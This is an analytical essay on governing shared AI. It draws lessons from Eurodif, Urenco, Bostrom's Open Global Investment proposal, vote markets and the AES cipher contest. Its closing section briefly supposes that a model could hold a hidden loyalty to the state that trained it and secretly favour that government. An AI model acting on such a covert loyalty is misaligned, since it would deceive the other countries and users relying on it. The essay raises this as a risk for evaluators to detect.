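The government that took power in Iran's 1979 revolution at first had no interest in nuclear power. It stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed, suspended its payments, and in June formally announced that it would not meet its commitments. It also abandoned two reactors Iran had ordered from a French company. Eurodif's first delivery of enriched uranium to Iran was not due until January 1981, so Iran broke the agreement before Eurodif had missed any delivery.

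Eurodif put its losses at more than 9 billion francs. It began arbitration, as its contracts allowed, and asked a Paris court to freeze the money France owed Iran, which was frozen by October 1979. Iran spent the next ten years trying to lift the freeze. In 1982 the Paris appeal court agreed that the loan repayments were public money of a foreign state and therefore immune. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984 and rejected Iran's last appeals in 1989. It reasoned that the loan had financed the same commercial venture that the dispute was about, so immunity did not apply.

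French judges decided all of this, although the 1982 ruling suggests that they were not simply doing what their government wanted. Iran's main weakness was that it had handed over the money years before it was due any uranium. When Iran defaulted, Eurodif could freeze a $1 billion debt within months, but Iran had no French asset of similar value to freeze if France defaulted.

### Hostages, bombings and the settlement

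France never denied owing the money. In October 1986 the two governments agreed on a partial repayment, and Iran confirmed the next month that it had received $330 million. By then pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon were holding French hostages and had named repayment of the loan as one of their demands, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986). Both governments denied that the repayment was connected to the hostages.

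The last three hostages came home in May 1988. Prime minister Jacques Chirac thanked Iran for interceding with the kidnappers, and his spokesman confirmed talks were under way on repaying the final third of the loan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did Nothing Dishonorable to Get Hostages, Chirac Says*. The Deseret News' *Release of French Captives Came With Strings Attached* cited unnamed sources who said the loan was part of a deal. French officials denied paying a ransom. There is good evidence that the captors wanted the loan repaid, and the repayments and releases came close together, but whether Iran's government used the kidnappings to recover its money remains disputed.

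The case linking the loan to the Paris bombings of September 1986 is much weaker. The bombers, who killed 10 or 11 people, demanded the release of three prisoners. French officials accused Wahid Gordji, officially an interpreter at the Iranian embassy, of complicity. France broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in July 1987 because of a dispute over questioning him. A judge questioned him that November and released him without charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France, Iran to Restore Diplomatic Ties* (1988). Even if Gordji was involved, that would not show that the loan was the motive.

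By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again. That July its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, went to Paris to complete a settlement, and a French spokesman said that only "a grain of sand" remained in the way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, two French newspapers reported that Velayati had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment and that France had refused. Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the uranium.

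The two sides settled at the end of the year. Iran received $1.6 billion in all, including interest, and French companies received compensation for their losses. US prices had roughly doubled between the loan and the first repayment, so the $1.6 billion bought less than the original $1 billion could have bought when Iran lent it. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990 and delivered no uranium.

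Iran kept its shares, but the 1991 agreements gave it no access to the technology and no right to enriched uranium (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007). Sofidif could still take part in the work of Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends to its owners. In 2007 France was also withholding Iran's dividend, because the UN Security Council had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy agency.

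Iran defaulted first, and by 1991 Western governments had placed it under sanctions, so this was more than a case of a host country cheating a foreign investor. But an investor most needs a right to supply when relations are bad, and by then Iran's stake gave it no way to obtain the uranium.

### The Treaty of Almelo

Urenco's owners relied much less on shareholders' rights. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The treaty, which the UK government published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), entitles each country, or a company it names, to an equal share of the joint businesses. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises these businesses and makes every decision unanimously.

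The companies need the committee's approval to choose the site of a major plant, change their ownership, or send equipment or technical information outside the three countries. The committee can also give them orders. The treaty gives each government a veto on these matters, whereas a majority vote of shareholders would have let any two countries overrule the third.

Vetoes can easily produce deadlock, and the treaty limits this in two ways:

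- A government that wants to start new commercial research on centrifuges must first offer the work to the joint companies. If they do not accept within four months, it can go ahead alone, although it must offer them the results before using them.
- The companies must do their best to fill every order from customers in the three countries. They have to fill an order if the customer's side provides whatever extra finance the companies and the other governments will not. A veto in the committee therefore can't easily become a way of cutting off a partner's fuel.

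The first two plants were at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. West Germany initially got the headquarters of the company that would design and build them, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1969). The German plant, at Gronau, opened in the 1980s.

The treaty's formal remedies are weaker than its vetoes. A dispute goes to the committee, then to the governments, and finally to arbitrators whose ruling is binding. But any government can block arbitration on security grounds, and almost any serious quarrel about enrichment could qualify. After ten years a country could also leave on one year's notice, although the rules on secrecy and weapons would still apply.

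Each Urenco owner's best protection was probably having its own plant and engineers. If the Dutch government had seized the Almelo plant in 1990, Britain and Germany could have continued enriching uranium at home. The 1946 plan for a "strategic balance" of nuclear plants was meant to provide similar protection.

France eventually needed Urenco's centrifuge technology to replace the diffusion process that it had kept to itself at Eurodif. Its state-owned nuclear company, Areva, bought half of Urenco's centrifuge business, and in 2005 France signed a further treaty with Urenco's three governments to govern the arrangement. Eurodif's plant closed in 2012. A host that refuses to share its technology may still lose its advantage if a better method appears elsewhere.

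### The theft of Urenco's designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. He saw secret centrifuge designs, partly because his employer had him help translate German documents into Dutch. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan, where he used the designs to build an enrichment programme that produced material for bombs. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

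The Joint Committee's veto over transfers abroad did not stop Khan, because he took the designs without seeking approval. National projects leak as well, but Urenco had to share secrets across countries, languages and subcontractors, and one careless employer was enough to expose them. An AI project that kept copies of its model in several countries would run the same risk, and thieves could use a stolen model without the years of work that Pakistan needed to turn drawings into working centrifuges.

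Khan's network later sold Urenco's technology to other countries, including Iran, which never received uranium from Eurodif. In a 2007 answer to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 121693*), the French government said that the network had made Iran an offer in 1987 and that Iran had secretly tested P1 centrifuges between 1999 and 2002. The P1 was a Pakistani machine based on a design Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

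Iran cites Eurodif as proof that it can't rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich its own uranium. The dates weaken this argument, since Khan's offer came four years before France refused to deliver. The frozen loan had already given Iran some reason for distrust, but Eurodif may also have been a convenient justification for a programme it wanted for other reasons.

### Why the outcomes differed

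| | Eurodif, from Iran's side | Urenco |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One plant, in France | Britain and the Netherlands, later Germany |
| Stake | 10%, held through a French-controlled company | Equal for each country |
| Veto | No known veto | One for each government |
| Technology | In French hands | Shared among the owners |
| Relations between owners | Broken off in 1987–88 | Allies throughout |
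| Remedy for breach | Arbitration and French courts | Arbitration, unless a government objected on security grounds |

Any of these differences could explain why Urenco lasted and Iran's investment failed, and so could Iran's decision to abandon nuclear power, which no voting rule would have prevented. Because the two cases differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

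Belgium and Spain each held about 11% of Eurodif, barely more than Iran, and had no enrichment plant of their own and no access to the technology. Eurodif still supplied its European partners. When reactor delays left Italy with more enrichment than it needed, it refused to sign a 1980 agreement on Eurodif's taxes and safeguards until it had negotiated a cut in its stake from 25% to 16.25%. A minority holding in a foreign plant can therefore work reasonably well for a friendly country that pays its bills.

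Urenco's safeguards never faced a comparable test, because none of its owners had a revolution or became an enemy of the others. If one had, the separate plants would probably have protected the other two better than the vetoes, because a hostile government could ignore a committee, but doing so would not let it shut down a plant in another country.

Foreign governments that bought shares in an American AI company would be in much the same position as Eurodif's minority owners, because the data centres and the weights would be under another state's jurisdiction. They could at least avoid Iran's mistake of paying so much in advance. If Iran had paid for uranium as it arrived, instead of lending $1 billion towards the plant, it would have lost future supplies after the break but kept its money. However, France would then have had less reason to let Iran join.

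## Open Global Investment and tradable shares in an AI company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. He argues that property law would protect them better than a treaty, and that a state that owned part of a project would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. Iran's stake in Eurodif, however, gave it neither uranium nor a say over the plant. Bostrom is tentative about the proposal and wrote it up mainly so that people could compare it with alternatives, such as an AGI project modelled on Intelsat.

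### How the model would work

Under Open Global Investment, companies would go on developing AGI under the laws of their host country, as they do now. Bostrom's most detailed example has one American company, which he calls AGI Corp. Anyone in the world could buy its shares on a stock exchange, and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) would buy large blocks. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity would own a significant part.

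The US government would regulate AGI Corp. It could block a product it thought unsafe, vet technical staff, or halt work on stronger models until the company met a safety standard. It might also help the company stay ahead, for instance by subsidising it or limiting competitors' access to chips. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

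Another version of the model has several competing companies and no official favourite. A state could then buy 10% of each plausible contender and be sure of owning 10% of the winner. A single developer, however, could more easily pause for safety work, as under MAGIC. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

Other governments would have some influence besides their shares. They could regulate AI products at home and lobby Washington. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres it had on their territory.

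Replying to a reader, Bostrom called the result a dual veto, since both the company and the host government would have to favour a project before it went ahead. Foreign shareholders would influence only the company's decision. For example, three countries that each owned 20% would together own most of AGI Corp, but the US government could still forbid whatever they voted for.

### One, ten and a thousand votes

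Shares can carry equal rights to profit but different numbers of votes. Bostrom's illustration has three classes, A, B and C, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. He does not specify how many shares each class would have. If, for example, 90% are class A, 9% are class B and 1% are class C, every 100 shares carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes.

| Class | Share of profits | Votes per share | Share of votes |
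|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 7.6% |
| B | 9% | 10 | 7.6% |
| C | 1% | 1,000 | 84.7% |

A state that bought a fifth of class A would receive 18% of the profits and have 1.5% of the votes. Even the 1.5% overstates its influence, because the class C holders win every vote if they vote together. The other shareholders then have zero voting power on the indices used earlier for the Intelsat plan. A two-thirds rule for major decisions would not change this. With these proportions, the other shareholders could block a two-thirds decision only if class C had fewer than 360 votes per share, and could win an ordinary majority only if it had fewer than 180.

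The 20% cap would not help much either, because it limits shares, not votes. A country with 20% of the shares would have 1.7% of the votes if it held only class A, but 93% if it held all of class C, all of class B and a little of class A. Just under 0.6% of the company's shares would carry a majority of the votes if they were all class C. To limit control, a cap would have to apply to votes, as Intelsat's 40% limit did.

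Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely distributed, but he also suggests who might get each class. Anyone could buy class A, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and class C might go to founders and other key parties. In a footnote, he adds that the US could offer countries the right to buy class C if they helped it restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The states with the most reason to fear the project would therefore probably get the shares with the fewest votes.

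### Why a rival might hold back

A state with a large stake would profit if the project succeeded and would lose money by sabotaging it. Bostrom also expects some of the state's wealthy and powerful citizens to own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose an attack. He hopes investment would give rivals an alternative to hostility, since they could share in the profits and have some say in what the company developed.

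Bostrom largely accepts that rivals would probably build their own AI systems even if they could buy shares in American companies. He writes that China might do so even if it had invested heavily in those companies and trusted the United States to respect its property, because the US government might still refuse to sell it the most capable AI. But he argues that rivals would have even more reason to race against an American government project or a company they could not invest in. Owning shares might make their own efforts somewhat less urgent, and could be enough to dissuade them from racing if it became overwhelmingly clear that doing so was extremely dangerous.

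A rough calculation supports both the concession and the reply. Suppose the first AGI will bring its owner profits of 100, and a rival state would have a 30% chance of winning a race to build it. The chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing is 20% if the rival races and 5% if it stands aside. With a 20% stake in the leading company, the rival can expect 0.95 × 20 = 19 from standing aside. It can expect 0.8 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) = 35.2 from racing, because it still collects on its shares if the leading company wins.

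| Rival's position | Expected value of standing aside | Expected value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| No stake, 20% risk of disaster in a race | 0 | 24 |
| 20% stake, 20% risk | 19 | 35.2 |
| 20% stake, 60% risk | 19 | 17.6 |
| 20% stake, 60% risk, even chance that the host lets it collect | 9.5 | 14.8 |

With these numbers, the stake changes the rival's decision only if a race is very dangerous (a risk of disaster above about 57%) or the rival is very unlikely to win (a chance below about 5%). The last row shows the commitment problem again. Even when a race is dangerous enough that a rival with secure shares would stay out, the rival races if it thinks the host is as likely as not to take the shares away.

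The effect would be much stronger if a state that raced had to forfeit its shares. The rival in the example would then choose not to race once the risk of disaster in a race exceeded about 37%. Bostrom's plan attaches no such condition to ordinary shares, and one would be hard to add because somebody would have to decide whether a country's AI research counted as racing. If the US government decided, it would have a ready excuse for the expropriation that the plan is supposed to prevent.

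The calculation also includes only money. Bostrom acknowledges that a large enough gap in economic growth would probably lead to a gap in military power, which a fifth of the profits would not close. Shares may still help win the cooperation of countries that have no realistic chance of building AGI first. These countries have little to give up by standing aside, and some of them could otherwise help a saboteur or host a competing project.

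### Whether shares are fairer than a national project

Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would be more equal than a project owned by the United States alone. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for world wealth, and he estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, since shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth.

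The Gini coefficient for a US national project is about 0.96, on the generous assumption that every American has an equal stake. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. When a fraction f of people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − f, or 0.958 here.

The Gini coefficient for individuals does not depend on which country the owners live in. China has about 17% of the world's population, so a Chinese national project with equal stakes for its citizens would score 0.83 and look fairer than world stock ownership. Few people outside China would feel better represented by it. If the aim is to reassure other countries, one should measure how ownership is spread between countries. Bostrom's better argument for his model, which he makes separately, is that people almost anywhere could own shares, whereas an American national project would exclude every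 other country.

The Gini coefficient also measures ownership, not control. In the example with three classes, suppose only a handful of people hold class C and the remaining votes are spread as unequally as the world's shares. The Gini coefficient for votes is then about 0.99, higher than the national project's. With one vote per share it would stay at 0.90 to 0.92, so Bostrom's comparison holds for influence only if the company has close to a single share class.

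Critics object that the poor would be left out. One per cent of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $10 billion, which many governments could not afford, and if held as class A shares it would carry less than 0.1 per cent of the votes. Bostrom agrees that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per head, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. Countries could also tax their residents' gains and spend the money on public services, though he notes that by default most of the tax on the company's profits would go to its host country.

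He adds that if AGI brings astronomical wealth, even a tiny share, or a small gift from a generous owner, could meet almost any material need. That may be true of medicines and housing, but it does not help a country that wants a say in how the system behaves.

Another objection, from Wei Dai, a cryptographer who turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, is that the model would reward founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that it would be wrong to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily. His reply is reasonable as far as money goes, but a tax on profits would leave founders with their votes, which are the bigger concern for a state that depends on the system.

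### What happens when votes are for sale

The American share of Intelsat's votes fell only after years of negotiation. A state that wanted more influence over AGI Corp could quickly buy shares from existing holders. In principle, this is the kind of compensated exchange that bargaining theory recommends. States that cared most about the system could acquire the most influence, and the others would get money that they valued more than the influence they gave up.

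*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) studies what happens when committee members can trade votes before a majority decision. In one example, two voters want the same outcome, which is worth 10 to one and 12 to the other. A third voter wants the opposite outcome, which is worth 30 to her. The first two would win a majority vote, although the third would lose more than they gain together. If she bought both their votes for 13 each, all three would be better off.

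But she needs only one of those votes. If she pays 11 to the voter who values the outcome at 10, she can decide the matter alone. The other voter's vote is then worthless, and he has lost an outcome worth 12 to him without compensation. The basic defect of a vote market is that two traders can make a bargain that harms someone who took no part in it.

It also makes the market hard to analyse, because often no price exactly balances supply and demand. Casella and colleagues therefore looked for a price at which the two match on average. In the equilibrium they found, only the two voters who care most try to buy, each seeking just enough votes for a majority. Everyone else sells, because a single vote is worth little if somebody else is about to hold a majority. So whenever anyone trades, one voter ends up deciding alone.

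Buying control can cost surprisingly little. With n voters, each vote usually costs about v/(n + 1), where v is what the decision is worth to the voter who values it second most. In one nine-person experimental market, the decision was worth between 105 and 753 to each voter, and the second-highest value was 501, so the predicted price was about 50 per vote. The voter who valued the decision at 753 could spend about 200 on the four extra votes she needed to control it.

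Selling votes shifts decisions towards people who care more, but usually too far. Casella and colleagues proved that in a large enough committee, a market for votes leaves voters worse off on average than majority voting without trading. With 501 voters, the market does better only if the decision matters at least about 20 times as much to the keenest voter as it does to the others on average. The proof assumes that each voter is equally likely to favour either side, whatever the others want.

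Students at the California Institute of Technology took part in eight sessions to test the theory in June 2009, half with five people and half with nine. Each student had one vote and would win a private sum if their side prevailed. They traded votes by computer for two minutes, then voted, and repeated this 20 times. They paid more for votes than the theory predicted for people indifferent to risk, but prices fell as they gained experience. In six of the eight markets, the long-run price was consistent with buyers who disliked risk. One person acquired a majority of the votes less often than predicted, but this outcome occurred 80% of the time in the late rounds of the five-person markets.

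Rival blocs of states often know which side the others are on, but the first model leaves this out. *Democracy undone. Systematic minority advantage in competitive vote markets* (2014) covers this case. Only the voter who cares most on each side tries to buy a majority, so the outcome depends on those two bidders rather than on how many voters each side has. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small the minority is. If 90 governments wanted to delay a dangerous model and 10 wanted to release it, vote trading would give the 10 a roughly even chance of winning.

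These results apply to votes that people can buy separately, for a single decision. An ordinary share also carries a right to profits, so its owner won't sell it for very little, and a buyer who wants a majority has to pay for half the company. This makes control of AGI Corp much harder to buy than control of a committee. Splitting shares into classes removes much of that protection. Class C in the earlier example has 85% of the votes and 1% of the profits, so a market in class C would be close to a market in votes alone and would need strict rules on who could buy. Many companies have a rule that turns shares with extra votes into ordinary ones when the holder sells them. This prevents an outsider from buying control, but it leaves the founders in charge.

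A cap on each country's votes would also make it harder for one state to dominate. However, allied governments could agree to vote together, and a government could buy shares through companies in other countries. Votes can also become concentrated without anyone planning it. Bostrom cites research finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three American fund managers, together cast about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. He compares this to citizens delegating power to elected representatives. But a foreign saver who bought shares in AGI Corp through one of these funds would normally hand the vote to an American company.

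Trading also weakens the argument that owning shares discourages sabotage. A state that owns a fifth of AGI Corp has a strong reason not to wreck it, but it could sell the shares first, or even bet on the price falling. A large sale might therefore look like preparation for an attack and alarm the host. Rivals that want to reassure one another through investment should probably have to keep their shares for several years, but that would remove some of the flexibility that made tradable shares attractive.

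### Slices of compute

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might one day receive a slice of the computing power that runs an advanced model. People could use their slice, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. Altman was talking about individuals, but the same could work for states. A country with 2% of the computing power could use it in its hospitals and tax offices and rent out the rest.

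A slice would let its holder use the AI system but carry no vote, so it would give even less control than a class A share. It may still be worth more to a government that mainly wants a working service, because a share pays its dividend in money, and in June 2026 foreign customers could not buy access to Anthropic's best models.

The value of a slice would depend on its terms. If it were a fixed amount of compute, a 2% slice would shrink to 0.2% if the operator expanded its data centres tenfold. Defining the slice as a percentage would avoid this, but the operator could still reserve its best model for its own use. If resale were allowed, a poor country could sell unused hours, but it might also sell hours that it later needed. Some sales would also require the host's consent, judging by the American rule on remote access to advanced chips.

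If a country had its slice of the computing power in a data centre on its own territory, along with a copy of the weights, it could keep running the model after a quarrel with the host. That would give it some real control, so the host would probably resist the arrangement.

### State investors in practice

State-owned funds already own parts of American AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024, and Anthropic named the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. The US order of June 2026 applied to every foreign person, including those from countries whose funds had invested in Anthropic. Owning shares did not protect those countries' access, and this is the closest thing to a test of whether it can. But the holdings were small, and a 20% stake might have secured a warning or a hearing.

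Investors in a private company may not get voting rights. Wei Dai recalled that Anthropic offered him an investment through a separate company, whose manager would have held the voting rights. He understood that this was common among start-ups.

A stock-market listing would let more people invest without necessarily giving them more influence. Bostrom explains that AI companies have stayed private partly to avoid disclosing their plans to competitors and to protect their founders' control. He suggests that a company could go public and still protect that control by issuing several classes of shares with different voting rights. Large technology companies have done this for years. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes with less than a sixth of the shares. Anthropic was preparing in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. If it chose a similar structure, foreign governments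 could buy the right to a large part of its profits and still be unable to win a shareholder vote.

The host can also limit votes by law. In the United States, CFIUS, a government committee, screens foreign investments for risks to national security. It can block a foreign investor from taking control of a company, and sometimes from buying a significant minority stake. It can also approve a purchase on conditions, such as a cap on the investor's ownership or limits on its votes and access to information. A 2018 law lets it review even a small stake in a company with critical technology if the stake comes with a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a part in important decisions about that technology. A state fund that wants quick approval therefore has good reason to give up the rights that would give it influence.

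Bostrom acknowledges that his model would need special waivers for investors from countries on bad terms with the United States. Without them, the screening would leave most rivals with little from their shares except income. The US government hardly needs shares to have influence over an AI company. It usually owns no part of defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, but it controls much of what they do because it is their main customer, decides who may see their secrets and can order them to put its contracts first.

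A summary of the proposal on LessWrong, a discussion forum, largely agrees about who would be in charge. Its comparison table lists investors as sharing in the benefits, but the host government and the company's leaders as controlling the project. The table mixes Bostrom's opinions with the summary writers' own judgments.

### Whether the host could take it back

Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be a tempting target for its own government. It might make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment. Defence contractors protect themselves by hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts, but an AGI company would have fewer jobs to offer.

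He suggests several ways to protect investors. One is for the company to keep some of its data centres and a copy of the weights abroad. This resembles the "strategic balance" of 1946 and carries the same risk of seizure by a host country. The US government would have to let the company send the weights abroad.

Foreign countries could also hold keys to the American data centres, which would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, stopping the system would require six countries to withhold theirs. A rival such as China would therefore need five partners to enforce its rights. The United States could also get around this control by copying the model elsewhere, as it could with MacAskill's kill switches.

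Bostrom places considerable weight on influential Americans who own shares. He compares them to the prominent local families that multinationals bring in as partners when they build in countries with unreliable courts. American shareholders would fight nationalisation, since they would lose their property too. But they would have much less reason to fight a law that forced only foreigners to sell, and might even benefit by buying the foreigners' shares cheaply.

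Bostrom added a legal argument for the model in an August 2025 appendix. A treaty is weak protection in American courts because Congress can override it with a later law. Bostrom gives the example of Britain's nuclear partnership with the United States. In wartime agreements with Churchill, Roosevelt promised that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946, once the bomb existed, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Shares are better protected because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, including property owned by foreigners.

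This is a clear case of a partner breaking its promise once it had become stronger, but shares might not have helped. The 1946 law stopped Americans from passing on nuclear secrets. If Britain had owned a fifth of an American atomic company, it could have kept the shares and still lost the technology. Similarly, the order of June 2026 did not take anyone's shares in Anthropic.

Compensation may also be the wrong remedy. Another of Bostrom's examples is the Black Hills of South Dakota. An 1868 treaty guaranteed them to the Sioux, but the US army seized them in 1876–77 after the discovery of gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the tribe about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. Similarly, a government that bought shares to influence an AI system would not regain that influence if a court awarded it money.

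Investors from hostile states have the weakest protection. Bostrom notes that American emergency laws have allowed the government to freeze or seize foreign assets, though courts have often reviewed such measures. When critics on LessWrong doubted that the United States could credibly promise to respect foreign holdings, he pointed out that investors still buy American bonds in large amounts. This is fair evidence that most of them expect to be repaid, but it is less reassuring for a rival state. Russia's central bank also held Western bonds, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022.

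Property law therefore seems likely to give friendly investors a fair chance of keeping their profits, but for rivals even the profits are doubtful, and neither group gets secure control. Timing weakens both groups' positions further, because shares in AGI Corp would pay most of their profits after full superintelligence, when the United States might be strong enough to rewrite the terms. Bostrom intends the model for the period before that point and thinks governance may need fundamental changes afterwards.

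## International competitions to choose a shared model

An international competition would give states a say in which AI model they share, whereas owning stock in an AI company gives them part of the profits from a model someone else chose. Teams from different countries would submit models, and the common system would be chosen under rules agreed beforehand. The rules could also keep several models in service and weight each by its score, for instance by using the score to set its share of users' requests.

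Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an international competition to choose a shared AI model, although the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* counted 49 proposals for new international AI bodies. Members of MacAskill's proposed AGI project would choose which company to hire by a vote rather than a competition. The best evidence comes from cryptography, where a US agency ran an open international contest to choose a cipher that much of the world now uses.

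### The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard

A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For two decades, American agencies and banks relied on a 1977 cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its keys were so short that in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours by trying one possible key after another.

The US government had already promoted another cipher in 1993, in a device called the Clipper Chip. The cipher was secret, and officials with a court order could recover the keys. The government let five outside experts examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) reports that their review persuaded few people. Manufacturers doubted that anyone abroad would buy such a product. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in the key-recovery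 system.

Smid led the next attempt, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked outsiders what the standard should require. It fixed the rules before anyone submitted a design. Entrants had to publish their ciphers in full, with working code, and agree to let anyone in the world use the winner without paying royalties. NIST could not pay entrants, so they competed only for prestige.

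Twenty-one teams sent in designs, of which 15 were complete. They came from twelve countries, according to Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues' *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2000). Cryptographers then spent almost two years looking for weaknesses. At the first conference, in August 1998, people in the audience suggested attacks while the designers were still taking questions. By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15.

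The organisers in Rome asked attendees which designs should become finalists. NIST treated the answers as unofficial, but that summer it chose the five designs with the most support. A second poll followed at the last conference, in April 2000. Its figures come from the mailing-list post *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*.

| Finalist | Designers' countries | 1999 poll, for and against | 2000 poll, for and against |
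|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Belgium | 77–1 | 86–10 |
| Serpent | Britain, Israel, Norway | 52–7 | 59–7 |
| Twofish | United States | 64–3 | 31–21 |
| RC6 | United States | 79–6 | 23–37 |
| MARS | United States | 58–6 | 13–84 |

Smid's team had heard a rumour that Europeans expected MARS, IBM's design, to win because IBM had worked with NIST on the old standard. At the last conference, a panel of the finalists' designers had to name the best design other than their own. Four of the five picked Rijndael, on condition that it scrambled the data more times. An international AI contest could usefully include the same question, since every government will probably rank its own country's model first.

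NIST made the final decision itself. Its staff considered giving each finalist a numerical score but found little agreement on how much each criterion should count. They also feared that a scoring system devised without much public discussion would look unfair. In October 2000 they chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, partly because it ran well on everything from smart cards to specialised hardware. NIST approved the standard in December 2001.

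### Why the result was trusted

Foreigners had some reason to distrust this contest, since an American agency wrote the rules and picked the winner. But they had to take little on trust, because many skilled people were looking for faults in the ciphers and had no reason to hide them. Entrants improved their own chances by breaking a rival's cipher, and academics could publish their attacks. Partial successes were informative too. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers usually attack versions with fewer rounds first. If the best attack on a ten-round cipher gets through seven rounds, anyone can see roughly how much safety margin remains.

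Choosing a Belgian design over three American ones also made it hard to allege favouritism. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, did not enter. Smid writes that if it had won, some people would have thought the contest was rigged. The NSA later approved AES for protecting American secrets. It would be unlikely to have done so if it knew of a weakness that other countries might also find.

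Once NIST had chosen a cipher, it also had no way to stop others from using it. During the contest, US export rules limited what foreigners could do with the candidates' software, but the restriction stopped mattering once programmers abroad wrote their own versions from the published descriptions. By contrast, the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 worked because Anthropic's foreign customers had no copy of the model to run. AES users did not need a promise of continued access, so the commitment problem did not arise.

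NIST never fixed one weakness in the contest. It wanted the NSA's opinion of the candidates, but the NSA might have reported a flaw and insisted on keeping it secret, which would have forced NIST to reject a design without saying why. The agencies discussed this problem but found no good solution. Smid says only that the situation never arose.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST adopted a standard in a very different way. Encryption keys come from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. NIST recommended several methods of generating them, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG. In the talk *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2014) says that the NSA supplied this method. It uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict the rest of the generator's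 output from a small sample.

Cryptographers had pointed out problems at the time. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which suggested that the NSA had sabotaged the method. NIST immediately advised people to stop using it, and removed it from the draft standard in April 2014. NIST cited its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm", as quoted in Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014). Outside experts who reviewed the affair blamed a shortage of cryptographers at NIST and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014).

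NIST had published the details of both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Publication let critics find the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG, but NIST could ignore them. The AES contest had fourteen other designs, so a candidate under suspicion could lose to one of them. Because the same agency ran both processes, the organiser's reputation would be poor evidence that an AI competition was fair.

### From ciphers to AI models

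A specialist can read the whole description of AES in an afternoon, but nobody can tell from reading a frontier model's weights what the model will do in every situation. Tests show only how it behaved in the cases tested. Unlike a cipher, a model could also have a hidden loyalty to the country that trained it. The next section discusses how well inspection could detect one. The NSA's own use of AES offered other users some reassurance, but a government's use of its own model would not, because a model that secretly favoured that government would do it no harm.

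Updates are a further problem. Many commenters wanted NIST to add rounds to some of the finalists, but it refused, partly because the change would have made much of the previous two years' testing out of date. AI developers change their models every few months, and each change raises the same problem. A competition could require the winner to freeze its model, but the members would then be using an old system within a year. If it allowed updates, the members would have to retest each one or trust a model that was never in the contest.

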